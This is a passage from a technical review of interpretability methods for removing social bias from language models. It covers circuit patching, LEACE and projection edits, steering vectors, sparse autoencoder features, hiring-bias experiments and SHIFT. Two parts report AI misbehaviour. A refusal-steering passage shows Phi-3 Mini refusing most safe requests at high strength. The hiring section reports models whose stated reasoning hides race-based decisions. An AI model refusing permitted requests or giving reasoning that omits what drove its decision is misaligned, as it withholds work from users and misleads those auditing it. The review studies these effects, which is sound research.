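If the edges behind a bias also support other abilities, patching them will damage those abilities. Chandna and colleagues found that patching the top 400 edges for nationality bias in GPT-2 Small reduced the bias by 36%, but also reduced performance by 23% on judging whether sentences are grammatical and by 20% on finding names in text. In Llama-2, with the "As expected," wording, patching reduced the bias by 35% and changed the other two scores by only 0.01%. One likely reason for the difference is that the 400 edges were 1.2% of all the edges in GPT-2 Small, while the 3,000 patched in Llama-2 were 0.2%. In one case, patching increased the bias in GPT-2 Large by 9%.

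The patched values may themselves have caused some of the damage. To patch an edge during a language test, Chandna and colleagues needed a corrupted version of each test sentence, which they made by replacing every noun with "XYZ" or by swapping two words at random. Copying values from such a sentence into the model would probably lower its scores whichever edges they patched. They did not try random edges for comparison, so they could not tell how much of the damage came from the patched values and how much from the choice of edges.

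Prama and colleagues did include random edges. These are their results for patching 1% of the edges, with HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, as the measure of language ability:

| Model | Bias score, top edges | Bias score, random edges | HellaSwag, top edges | HellaSwag, random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | −3.2% | −1.6% | −7.0% | −5.5% |
| GPT-2 Large | −14.8% | −5.7% | −23.7% | −29.0% |
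| Llama-2 7B | −26.4% | −6.3% | −64.2% | −65.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | −35.6% | −9.9% | −54.0% | −50.4% |

Patching random edges did about as much damage as patching the bias edges, so the results don't show that the bias edges matter more for language than other edges do. Prama and colleagues still conclude that the bias is entangled with general language processing. Before giving their results, they had said that entanglement would show up as more damage from patching the bias edges than from patching random ones, but they found little or no difference.

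The same comparison appears in their results for perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Patching 1% of the edges in GPT-2 Small raised perplexity by 440 for the top edges and by about 1.6 million for the random ones. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a perplexity of only 50,257, so patching the random edges broke the model, yet it lowered the bias score by only 1.6%. The corrupted texts in the language tests probably differed from the originals much more than the corrupted bias prompts did, since only the name of a group changed in those prompts. Some of the perplexity figures may also be wrong, because the increases for the top 5% of edges end in the digits 092.63 in three models.

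The damage also makes the fall in the bias score harder to interpret. The score depends on how much probability the model gives to positive words, so a damaged model that spreads its probability over thousands of unsuitable words will score lower without becoming fairer. Prama and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the reduction, and they present patching as a way to diagnose bias, not to remove it.

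*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* gives better evidence of entanglement, though not for bias in particular. Removing a task's circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. Circuits made of individual neurons were far more specific, with a gap of 29.4 points, but they varied between examples. Typically only about 4% of the neurons in the circuit for one example belonged to the task's overall circuit. Patching whole components is therefore likely to affect other abilities, and patching individual neurons may work for only some sentences.

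### Retraining the located heads

Chintam and colleagues reported much less damage. They used three methods to find the ten attention heads in GPT-2 Small that contributed most to gender bias, and all three agreed on five of them. They then fine-tuned only these heads, rather than patching them, on sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns.

Fine-tuning the located heads raised perplexity from 23.7 to between 27.6 and 27.8, while fine-tuning the whole model raised it to 34.2. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model assigns higher probability to the more stereotyped of two sentences, the score fell from 0.58 to 0.55 or 0.56, where 0.50 means no preference. Fine-tuning ten random heads left this score at 0.58, so the choice of heads mattered. On WinoBias, the pronoun sentences that Vig and colleagues also used, fine-tuning the located heads barely helped (0.63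 to 0.62), and fine-tuning all of the last four attention layers worked better (0.60).

However, fine-tuning the ten random heads raised perplexity to 27.7, about the same as fine-tuning the located heads. The damage was smaller than with full fine-tuning because fewer weights changed, not because of which heads the researchers chose.

The fine-tuning results differ from those of the patching studies largely because the two methods change the network differently. Patching overwrites everything an edge carries with values from another sentence, and the rest of the network cannot adapt. Fine-tuning changes weights in small steps, each of which rewards the model for predicting real sentences, so a head can lose some of its bias while keeping much of its other function. Chintam and colleagues' result therefore doesn't contradict the evidence that tasks share components.

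A more selective edit would change only the part of a component's output that carries the bias. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* notes that its findings apply less directly to methods that modify a direction in the activations, because these methods do not alter entire components.

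## Experiments that erase or steer a direction

Researchers edit a model's activations along a direction to erase an attribute, such as an applicant's gender, or to steer the model towards a behaviour. They usually compute the direction as the difference between the mean activations for two sets of inputs.

### Three ways to edit an activation

Let $h$ be an activation and $u$ a direction of length 1, so that $h \cdot u$ is the activation's position along the direction. The three common edits are

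$$\text{addition: } h' = h + \alpha u$$
$$\text{projection: } h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$
$$\text{affine edit: } h' = h - (h \cdot u - b)\,u$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions.

Suppose $u$ points along the first entry, and the averages for men's and women's résumés lie at 3 and 1, so $b = 2$. For a résumé with the activation (2.8, 5), addition with $\alpha = -1$ gives (1.8, 5), projection gives (0, 5), and the affine edit gives (2, 5).

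Addition shifts every résumé by the same amount, so the group averages become 2 and 0, which are as far apart as before. If later layers respond in proportion to the position, the gap between men and women does not change. Addition can change a model's overall behavior, but it is a poor way to make the model ignore an attribute.

Projection and the affine edit both close the gap by giving every résumé the same position, but they use different positions. Projection sets it to 0, and the later layers may respond badly to that because training fitted them to positions around 1 to 3. In preliminary tests for *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks found that projection worked on two open models but severely impaired Google's Gemma-3 models, so they used the affine edit.

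### From repeated projection to LEACE

Projecting out one direction often fails to hide an attribute. After Bolukbasi and colleagues had deleted a gender direction from word embeddings, a classifier could still tell whether most words had originally leaned male or female. *Null It Out* (2020) explains that several directions can each carry part of the information, and introduces iterative nullspace projection as a remedy. Researchers train a linear classifier to predict the attribute, project out the direction of its weights, train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat. But each projection shrinks the activations, and enough projections would reduce them to zero, as *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out.

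*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of this procedure with a single projection along the difference between the groups' averages. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the rest of the space less, but the repeated projections scored better on one test of word associations.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear predictor can beat a constant guess at an attribute if and only if the groups' average activations differ. Equal averages rule this out because replacing each activation with its group's average cannot increase a linear predictor's expected loss, provided the loss is convex, as the usual training losses are. When the averages are equal, this replacement makes all the activations identical, so a constant guess does at least as well as the predictor.

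Many edits equalise the averages. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the mean squared change. For an attribute with two groups, its formula reduces to

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot (h - \mu)}{w \cdot \Delta}\,\Delta, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average activation, $\Delta$ is the difference between the group averages, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Under Hai and Li's assumptions, $w$ is the direction of the best linear probe. The edit therefore reads the attribute with a probe that cancels noise, but moves the activation along the difference of means.

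An invented example shows how the methods differ. Suppose gender adds 1 to the first entry for men and subtracts 1 for women, while work experience moves both entries up or down together, and everything averages to zero over the whole dataset. Then $\Delta$ = (2, 0), and $w$ points along (1, −1). Take a man and a woman whose experience adds 3 to both entries:

| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | (4, 3) | (2, 3) |
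| One round of nullspace projection | (3.5, 3.5) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| Projection along the difference of means | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| LEACE | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |

One round of nullspace projection removes the probe's direction, but the two applicants' representations still differ, so a new classifier can tell them apart. Projection along the difference of means removes the gap between them but also erases experience from the first entry. LEACE removes the gap and keeps experience in both entries.

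### What linear erasure leaves behind

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose the activations for women all lie at 0 along some direction, while half of those for men lie at −1 and half at 1. Both averages are 0, so LEACE removes nothing, but squaring the position separates the groups perfectly. Attention heads and MLPs are nonlinear, so the rest of the network could do something similar. *Shielded Representations* tries to remove this nonlinear information by training neural-network classifiers instead of linear ones and using their gradients to decide how to move each activation. This method doesn't guarantee protection against classifiers stronger than the ones used in training.

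Even a linear score can stay informative after LEACE erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE's theorem concerns expected loss, while the AUC measures ranking. If all the women's activations are 0, while three quarters of the men's are 1 and the rest are −3, both groups average 0. But a random man scores above a random woman 75% of the time, so the AUC is 0.75.

The attribute may also remain readable within one category of the task. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* contrasts LEACE's condition, which applies to the data as a whole, with one that applies within each category. Suppose junior men lie at 1 and junior women at 3, while senior men lie at 3 and senior women at 1. With equal numbers in each cell, both sexes average 2, which satisfies LEACE's condition, but a system that screens only junior applicants could still tell men from women. The paper also notes that LEACE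 removes at most one direction for a two-group attribute, so one edit could not equalise the groups' averages in every category if the differences lay along several directions.

In a deep network, later attention heads can bring the attribute back from other tokens. *LEACE* therefore applies the edit to every layer in turn, a procedure called concept scrubbing. These mathematical results don't establish whether a model's decisions will become fairer, which depends on how the model uses the information that remains.

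### Hiring bias that prompts did not remove

Karvonen and Marks took 111 real résumés for information technology jobs, changed the names and pronouns to signal a Black or White man or woman, and asked models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to a long statement about equal opportunity. When the prompts had little other context, the instructions worked, and all four open models showed gaps between groups below 2 percentage points, averaged over the instructions.

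The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's or General Motors' careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points. The race gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, and Meta's description alone produced race gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all leading models in mid-2025. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

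The experiment does not establish why the bias runs in this direction. The praise for diversity on Meta's page might explain it, but the gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted those passages, and they also appeared with a description of Palantir, another technology company.

Asking the three leading models to reason briefly before answering removed the gap when the prompt used Meta's description, but the gap returned when the prompt required high selectivity. Neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender in the reasoning. The researchers also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's identity, and found no mention there either. In one case, given the same résumé, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" on the grounds that her skills from government work were transferable, and rejected "Todd Baker"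 partly for his government and military background. The bias is unverbalized, like the biases in Arcuschin and colleagues' loan decisions.

Removing names from applications would not solve the problem. The researchers anonymised the résumés and added a line about membership of a college's alumni network. The open models favoured candidates from the historically Black Howard University and Morehouse College over those from the mostly White Georgetown and Emory.

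### Editing race and gender out of the decision

Karvonen and Marks computed race and gender directions from a separate set of short, artificial decision scenarios. At each layer, they subtracted one group's average activation from the other's, divided each entry by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1. They then applied the affine edit for both directions at every token and layer while the model read the real résumés. Gaps fell to less than 1 point in most tests and stayed below 2.5 points in all.

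The edit also worked on the résumés with college affiliations, although its directions came from explicit signals such as names. This suggests the models inferred race from the colleges instead of just reacting to their prestige. Editing random directions would be a useful comparison, because a disruption unrelated to race might also shrink a gap.

The researchers measured the cost with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by how often the models accepted candidates in the realistic setting:

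| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Change in points | Acceptance before | Acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | −0.10 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | −0.48 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | −1.11 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | −3.71 | 53.5% | 67.0% |

They attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias. That could explain the 6.8-point fall in Mistral, since lowering one group by 11 points lowers the average by 5.5, and a gender gap could account for the rest. That explanation is less convincing for Gemma-3 12B, because closing even a 12-point race gap by raising the less favoured group would add only 6 points to the average, and the gender gaps were generally smaller than the race gaps. The edit probably also made this model more lenient, and an employer using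 it would interview a quarter more people.

One possible reason is that the midpoint came from the artificial scenarios. If that midpoint is not neutral for real résumés, moving every applicant to it still closes the gap but may also make the model more likely to accept them. In the simpler setting, where there was little bias to correct, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. Anyone who uses such an edit should therefore check acceptance rates as well as gaps, using realistic prompts.

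The results cover two racial groups, two genders and four open models. Karvonen and Marks also found the bias in closed models, but only the developers of those models could apply the edit.

### A race subspace that transferred poorly

Nguyen and Tan obtained weaker results with two much smaller models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025). They generated applicant profiles for 20 universities and 40 jobs, with names that suggested an Asian, Black, Latino or White applicant. Gemma admitted White applicants about 15 percentage points more often than Black ones, and LLaMA hired Asian applicants over 25 points more often than White ones.

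For each profile, the model makes four decisions on the same qualifications, one with a name from each racial group. The bias score is the standard deviation of these decisions, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, averaged over all profiles and multiplied by 100. A profile scores 0 if all four decisions agree, about 43 if one differs, and 50 if they split two against two. Gemma scored 13.5 in admissions, so the race associated with the name affected the decision on roughly 27% to 31% of profiles.

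Instructions against bias failed badly. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its bias score in admissions from 13.5 to 19.6. Telling it that race must not influence the decision brought its hiring score to 0, but only because it then rejected everyone. LLaMA tended to accept nearly everyone instead.

To find race inside the models, Nguyen and Tan used distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace (a set of directions) by trial. For two applicants $s$ and $t$, it replaces part of $t$'s activation:

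$$h_t' = P^{\perp} h_t + P h_s.$$

Here $P$ keeps only the part of an activation inside the subspace, and $P^{\perp}$ keeps everything else. Training adjusts the subspace until this swap changes the decision on $t$ the same way as giving $t$ the name of $s$. On test cases, the two kinds of swap led to the same decision 74% to 85% of the time. The method selects directions by their effect on decisions, so it avoids a probe's risk of finding information the model does not use.

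The researchers then replaced each applicant's component in the subspace with the average over a batch of applicants. This reduced Gemma's bias score by 37–57%, and LLaMA's by 32% in admissions. Editing a subspace found on the admissions task also reduced bias in hiring. But rewording the admissions prompt or stating race explicitly could make the edit fail, and the edit transferred even less well in LLaMA.

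Nguyen and Tan's results differ from Karvonen and Marks's partly because the two papers measure bias differently. Suppose that, out of 100 résumés, five get an interview only with a Black name and five only with a White name. Karvonen and Marks would record a gap of zero because the interview rates are equal, but Nguyen and Tan's score would count all ten résumés. An edit that removes a consistent preference but leaves some erratic decisions would therefore look nearly perfect on Karvonen and Marks's measure and mediocre on Nguyen and Tan's.

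The methods differ too. Nguyen and Tan fitted 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions to decisions made with one prompt template, so the search could easily have fitted details of that template. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer and averaged activations over many scenarios, so details peculiar to one scenario would tend to cancel out. Their models were also four to thirteen times larger. The two studies cannot show which of these differences matters most.

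### Steering on fairness questions

Other researchers have used addition to make models give less stereotyped answers. For *Shifting Perspectives* (2025), Siddique, Khalid and colleagues computed eight steering vectors for Mistral 7B, one for each type of bias, such as age or religion. Each vector came from 300 pairs of BBQ questions that were identical except for the answer letter at the end, which was the less stereotyped answer in one version and the more stereotyped one in the other. They chose the layer and the strength on separate validation questions. These are the average scores on the BBQ test questions and on MMLU:

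| Method | BBQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 52.1% | 50.7% |
| Prompt asking for fair answers | 61.1% | 34.4% |
| Model checks its own answers for bias | 55.4% | 41.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the same data | 58.4% | 27.3% |
| Steering vectors | 65.0% | 46.8% |

Steering did best on both tests, but the comparison was unfair to the other methods. The researchers tuned the strength of the steering vectors but used one fixed prompt. Their fine-tuned model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so the training had damaged it, making it a weak baseline. On StereoSet, which compares the probabilities of stereotyped and unstereotyped text, steering improved the score by only about 1 point on average, and fine-tuning did better.

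*FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) adds a vector only when a linear classifier predicts, from the activation at the last token, that the model is about to give a biased answer. The vector is computed from 110 pairs of BBQ questions. In Llama-3 8B, accuracy on BBQ rose from 71.0% to 90.2%. When the researchers removed the classifier and added the vector every time, accuracy fell to 62.2%, below that of the unedited model.

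A likely explanation is that the vector mainly pushes the model towards answering that it lacks the information, and does less to remove stereotypes. In Li and colleagues' example pair, the unbiased answer is "Not enough information". That push helps on the roughly half of BBQ's questions that lack the information needed to answer them, but does harm where the text contains the answer. Results on other tests fit this explanation. Accuracy rose in all six models on UNQOVER, a set of deliberately underspecified questions. On CrowS-Pairs, where the model compares two sentences and cannot decline to answer, the rate of stereotyped choices fell by only 0.4 to 1.5 points from near 70%.

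The BBQ result is probably too high as well. The researchers trained the classifier on four fifths of a pool that contained all 58,492 BBQ questions and then tested the system on BBQ, so it had probably seen most of the test questions. The pool also included MMLU questions, which may help explain why MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.4 points. Scores also barely changed on two science tests outside the pool, which provide more reliable evidence.

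### A gender direction without labels

In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) used the model's own word probabilities to label their data. They prompted the model to name the gender suggested by each sentence, then scored the sentence by the probability of female words minus the probability of male words. They averaged the activations for sentences with scores near zero and subtracted this neutral average from the other activations. They then averaged the female and male sides separately, giving more weight to stronger scores, and took the difference as the gender direction. The method needs no human labels, but someone must still suspect that gender matters and list the female and male words.

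The researchers then projected this direction out at one layer in eight models. The score's typical size (root mean square) fell from between 0.49 and 0.65 to between 0.02 and 0.37. Projecting out an ordinary difference of means instead left it between 0.05 and 0.60. The new method did better in six models, tied in one and did slightly worse in one.

These figures overstate how much bias the edit removed. Only half of the sentences had their explicitly gendered words replaced with neutral ones. When a sentence contains "she", "female" is the correct answer, and a score near zero means the model can no longer give it. The experiment shows strong control over the model's representation of gender, which includes information the model needs.

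When a direction is used on a new task, its neutral point may need to be reset. When Qwen-1.8B filled in pronouns, sentences' positions along the gender direction still tracked the model's preference for "she" or "he" (correlation 0.82), but most sentences lay too far towards the female side. Sentences for which the model preferred "he" could lie close to zero, so projection hardly changed them. Making the edit stronger did not fix this, but subtracting the average activation of a sample of the new sentences did, because it moved the zero point to the middle of the new data.

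Karvonen and Marks did not need this step to close the gaps between groups, because every applicant ended up at the same position, even if that position was not neutral. The neutral point matters more when the goal is a balanced answer to each question rather than equal treatment of two groups.

### Editing the weights

All these methods change activations while the model runs, so every copy of the model needs extra code. *GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) changes the weights instead. It starts from a sentence with a blank, such as "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could". It computes the gradient for "she", which shows how training would adjust each weight to make that word more likely, and then does the same for "he". Subtracting one gradient from the other cancels most of the changes unrelated to gender.

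A small network learns to compress the gradient $g$ for the correct word into a single number $z$, and to predict the difference between the two gradients from it:

$$z = \tanh(w_e \cdot g + b_e), \qquad D(z) = z\,w_d + b_d.$$

After training on many sentences, $z$ is close to 1 for one gender, close to −1 for the other, and usually close to 0 for words unrelated to gender. The researchers then change the model's weights from $W$ to $W + \alpha D(z)$. They try 240 combinations of $z$ and $\alpha$ and keep the one that best balances "he" and "she" without harming the model's general ability to predict text.

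One comparison ranked debiasing methods on two stereotype tests across seven models, with higher scores for better average ranks. For gender, combining GRADIEND with iterative nullspace projection scored highest, at 0.88. Iterative nullspace projection alone scored 0.67, GRADIEND alone 0.46, LEACE 0.36, and the unedited models 0.17. LEACE's low score shows that a proof about linear predictors does not guarantee good results on stereotype tests.

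Drechsel and Herbold deliberately made one version of each model favour women and another favour men. These versions scored 0.36 and 0.32, also better than the unedited models. A model that writes "he" for everybody no longer distinguishes nurses from engineers, so it can look less stereotyped while being badly skewed. The ranking leaves out this overall lean, so an auditor would need to measure it as well.

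Results for race and religion were much weaker. None of the methods significantly improved the score on the test of associations between embeddings. The version of GRADIEND that did best for race lowered the language modelling score by 5.5 points. The researchers attribute the weaker results to less careful training data, in which "Black" might be a colour and "Christian" a first name, and to each edit covering only two groups.

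### When prompting works better than steering

The hiring studies found that edits succeeded where prompts failed, but in *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that prompts worked better than edits. They tried to make Gemma-2 2B and 9B include each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in their answers. Another language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any of them is zero. Prompting scored 0.894, the best steering method 0.543 and a difference of means 0.239.

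This benchmark tests a different skill from removing a bias. A model can easily follow a prompt to mention the bridge. A steering vector has to be strong enough to produce that mention, but every increase in strength made the answers follow the user's instruction less well. A prompt to ignore an applicant's race is harder to follow, because the model may not be able to identify how race affects its decision.

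| Study | Goal | Edit | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Add a concept to free text | Addition | Prompting |
| Siddique and colleagues | Choose less stereotyped answers | Addition | Steering |
| Nguyen and Tan | Keep race out of decisions | Averaging within a subspace | Editing |
| Karvonen and Marks | Keep race and gender out of decisions | Affine edit | Editing plus prompting |

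All the steering methods that Wu and colleagues compared add a vector, so their benchmark gives no evidence about projection or affine edits, which remove differences between inputs. Karvonen and Marks kept the instructions against bias in the prompt when they applied their edit, so they showed that editing adds something to prompting, but not that editing can replace prompting.

Wu and colleagues also compared how well each method detects a concept with how well it steers. Linear probes were among the best detectors, with an average AUC of 0.940, but scored only 0.098 when the researchers used the same directions for steering. A difference of means detected concepts about as well (0.942) and steered more than twice as well. A direction that detects an attribute accurately can therefore steer poorly, so researchers have to test detection and steering separately.

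## Experiments that switch single features off or turn them up

A direction computed from two groups' averages combines everything that differs between the groups. A gender direction may include both the knowledge that Maria is usually a woman's name and the association of nursing with women, so erasing the direction could affect both. Sparse autoencoders divide activations into smaller parts, which might let researchers remove the stereotype and keep the knowledge.

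### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on a model's activations, leaving the model itself unchanged. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $f$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W x + c), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature $j$ has a fixed direction $d_j$ of length 1, and there are usually several times more features than entries in the activation. In the standard version, training minimises

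$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j.$$

The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.95, 0.32). It can rebuild the activation (3, 1) from the first two features at strengths 3 and 1, for a total of 4, or from the third alone at a strength of about 3.16. The penalty is lower for the single feature, so training tends to use the dictionary's limited space for combinations that occur often.

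Some sparse autoencoders drop the sparsity penalty and keep only the strongest few features. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained one of these on Microsoft's small Phi-3 Mini model. It has 24,576 features, of which 32 are active at a time.

To switch a feature off, researchers subtract $f_j d_j$ from the activation. This edit changes only activations in which the feature is active, whereas projection changes every activation that has a component along the direction. The features never reproduce the activation perfectly, so researchers often add the missing remainder back to keep the edit from doing other damage. Any information about gender in that remainder survives the edit.

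Training produces features without names. To label one, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most strongly, and a person or a language model describes what those inputs have in common. The label describes when the feature is active, which may poorly predict its effect on the output. A feature that makes sense to a reader may also reflect patterns in the input text rather than anything the model learned, and researchers often cannot tell which from the usual summary scores.

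Training needs no labelled groups, so a feature could reveal an attribute nobody had thought to test. But someone still has to pick the relevant features from tens of thousands or more.

### Removing a stereotype but keeping recognition

In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether a model can lose a stereotype and still recognise demographic groups. They gave Google's Gemma-2-9B lists of eight words and asked it to write a label after each one. In two tasks, the words were first names and the labels were races or genders. In two others, the model had to assign a race or gender to occupations such as nurse, sheriff and CEO, where any consistent answer is a stereotype. In a fifth task, the model had to give the level of education each occupation requires.

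For names, they measured accuracy. For the 41 occupations, they measured how far the distribution of labels $P$ was from a reference distribution $R$:

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, R) = \sum_c P(c) \log \frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

The score is 0 when the two match. The reference gives every label an equal share for race and gender, and is based on US labour statistics for education.

They chose the features to remove in two ways, taking the top 100 in each layer. Attribution ranks features by their estimated effect on the probability of the model's answer, using averaged gradients as in the improved versions of attribution patching. Correlation ranks them by how closely their strength follows the demographic label. These are the results of removing features found on the two name tasks:

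| Features removed | Accuracy on names | Bias score for occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Race: none | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Race: attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Race: correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| Race: on both lists | 95.1% | 1.784 |
| Gender: none | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| Gender: attribution | 88.0% | 0.644 |
| Gender: correlation | 87.5% | 0.656 |

For race, removing the attribution features lowered the bias score by 34% and accuracy on names by two points. Removing the same number of features that best track race, 100 per layer, raised the bias score, so the reduction was not simply an effect of removing that many features. Removing only the features that appeared on both lists also raised the bias score. Removing only the attribution features that were not on the other list achieved nearly the whole reduction (0.615).

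The 6% reduction for gender came almost entirely from three of the 41 occupations, so the result is much weaker than it looks. The score fell by 0.59 for cook and by 0.54 each for CEO and supervisor. These three changes lower the average by 0.041, out of a total reduction of 0.042. Nearly all the other occupations kept exactly the same score, so the model's gender stereotypes about them were practically unchanged.

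Removing race features also shifted some of the bias instead of reducing it. The labels became more even for engineers, developers and sheriffs but less even for janitors and carpenters. Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotypes and recognition rely on independent mechanisms, but also describe race bias as deeply entangled with recognition. For race, the table supports a position between these two claims, since part of the stereotype can be removed with a small loss of recognition.

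### When removal increased the bias

On the education task, removing the attribution features raised the score by 75%, from 1.692 to 2.969. The model began to answer "Bachelor" for almost everything. For teachers, for example, its answers went from a mixture of levels to a bachelor's degree every time. Shan and Mueller call this prior collapse, because the model falls back on a common answer. Removing the correlated features instead lowered the score to 1.172 and moved the answers closer to the real distribution.

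They conclude that each kind of bias needs its own method. The choice of reference may matter as much as the kind of bias. In the education task, a good score requires knowing which jobs need which degree. The features with the largest effect on the answer probably carry some of that knowledge, so removing them leaves the model with a default guess. In the race and gender tasks, the reference is an even split, so a model that assigned labels at random would get a perfect score. A lower (better) score on these tasks could therefore come from losing information about occupations as well as from losing stereotypes. The model's accuracy on names rules out general damage but does not test whether it still understands the occupations.

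Removing attribution features did some damage to the model's writing. It raised perplexity by 30% on average, and by 70.5% for the features found on the gender and occupation task. Removing the race features in the table raised it by only 3.4%.

The edit also depended on the prompt's format. When the model had to write the label before the word ("Asian - Ming") instead of after it, removing attribution features did little to reduce bias, even though Shan and Mueller had reselected the features for that format. This seriously limits an edit meant for ordinary text, where a group and an occupation can appear in either order.

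### Turning features up in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early test of turning features up, run on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then in commercial use. From millions of features, the researchers chose 29 related to social bias and politics. They added a multiple of each feature's direction to the residual stream, at strengths from −20 to 20, and gave the model multiple-choice tests. Between −5 and 5, scores on general knowledge (MMLU) stayed close to normal for all 29 features. Outside that range, scores fell sharply, and at the extremes the model could become unusable.

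Within the safe range, changing some features had roughly the effects their labels suggested. Moving a feature labelled as an anti-abortion stance from −5 to 5 made the model choose anti-abortion answers 50% more often. The same change also raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature labelled as immigration-related raised them by only 3.9%. A feature labelled "gender bias awareness" increased the gender bias score on BBQ by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although the feature was not necessarily active in text about age.

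Anthropic attributes such surprises partly to the labels. The researchers had picked features by the text that activates them, but turning up a feature that is active in discussions of gender bias does not necessarily make the model less biased. Shan and Mueller's results for race are consistent with this, since the features that correlated with racial group and the features that affected the answer had opposite effects on the bias.

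The results were more encouraging for two features, "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance". Turning up either one reduced bias scores in all nine categories of BBQ. With the multiple perspectives feature at strength 5, the age bias score fell by 17% and accuracy held steady. The neutrality feature slightly reduced accuracy, so it may partly make the model more likely to answer that it lacks the information, as Li and colleagues' steering vector probably did. In a small side experiment on the political questions, prompting worked about as precisely as steering.

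### Later results on turning features up

The safe range did not carry over to another model and another kind of feature. O'Brien and colleagues looked for features that make Phi-3 Mini refuse dangerous requests. They recorded which features were active while it refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, tested the candidates, and held the most effective one at a fixed high strength:

| Setting | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU | Arithmetic problems |
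|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Strength 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Strength 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The model never refused a question on the knowledge and arithmetic tests, so excessive refusal does not explain the lower scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the feature is entangled with general abilities. The scores may instead have fallen because holding any feature at a high value on every token pushes the activations far outside the range that later layers normally receive. Turning up unrelated features to a similar strength would help distinguish these explanations.

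Changing the strength of an edit can change what it does. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task when added alone but steer towards an unrelated third task when added together. An edit tested at one strength may therefore have a different effect at another, and two edits tested separately, say for race and for gender, also need to be tested together. Hewitt built these vectors on purpose, so they do not show how often ordinary features behave this way.

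### Letting a person choose the features

Marks and colleagues introduced SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) in 2024 to remove learned shortcuts from classifiers, whereas the studies discussed so far aimed to change a language model's answers. A later critique, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, describes the SHIFT experiment.

Marks and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell nurses from professors by their biographies. The probe used activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, averaged over each biography. In the training data every nurse was a woman and every professor a man, so the probe could succeed by detecting gender alone. On test data in which gender and occupation were unrelated, it was only 63% accurate, while a probe trained on balanced data reached 93%.

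SHIFT first ranks the sparse autoencoder features by their effect on the classifier's output. A person then looks at what activates each of the top features and decides whether it is relevant to the task. For example, they would keep a feature for hospitals but remove one for "she". Switching off the 55 features judged irrelevant raised accuracy to 88.5%, and retraining the probe with those features still off raised it to 93%. The method did not need any examples of male nurses or female professors.

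The critique argues that this test is too easy. Ten of the 55 features came from the word embeddings, before any layer had processed the text, so they could only reflect individual tokens. These results compare them with the rest, before any retraining:

| Features switched off | Accuracy | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |
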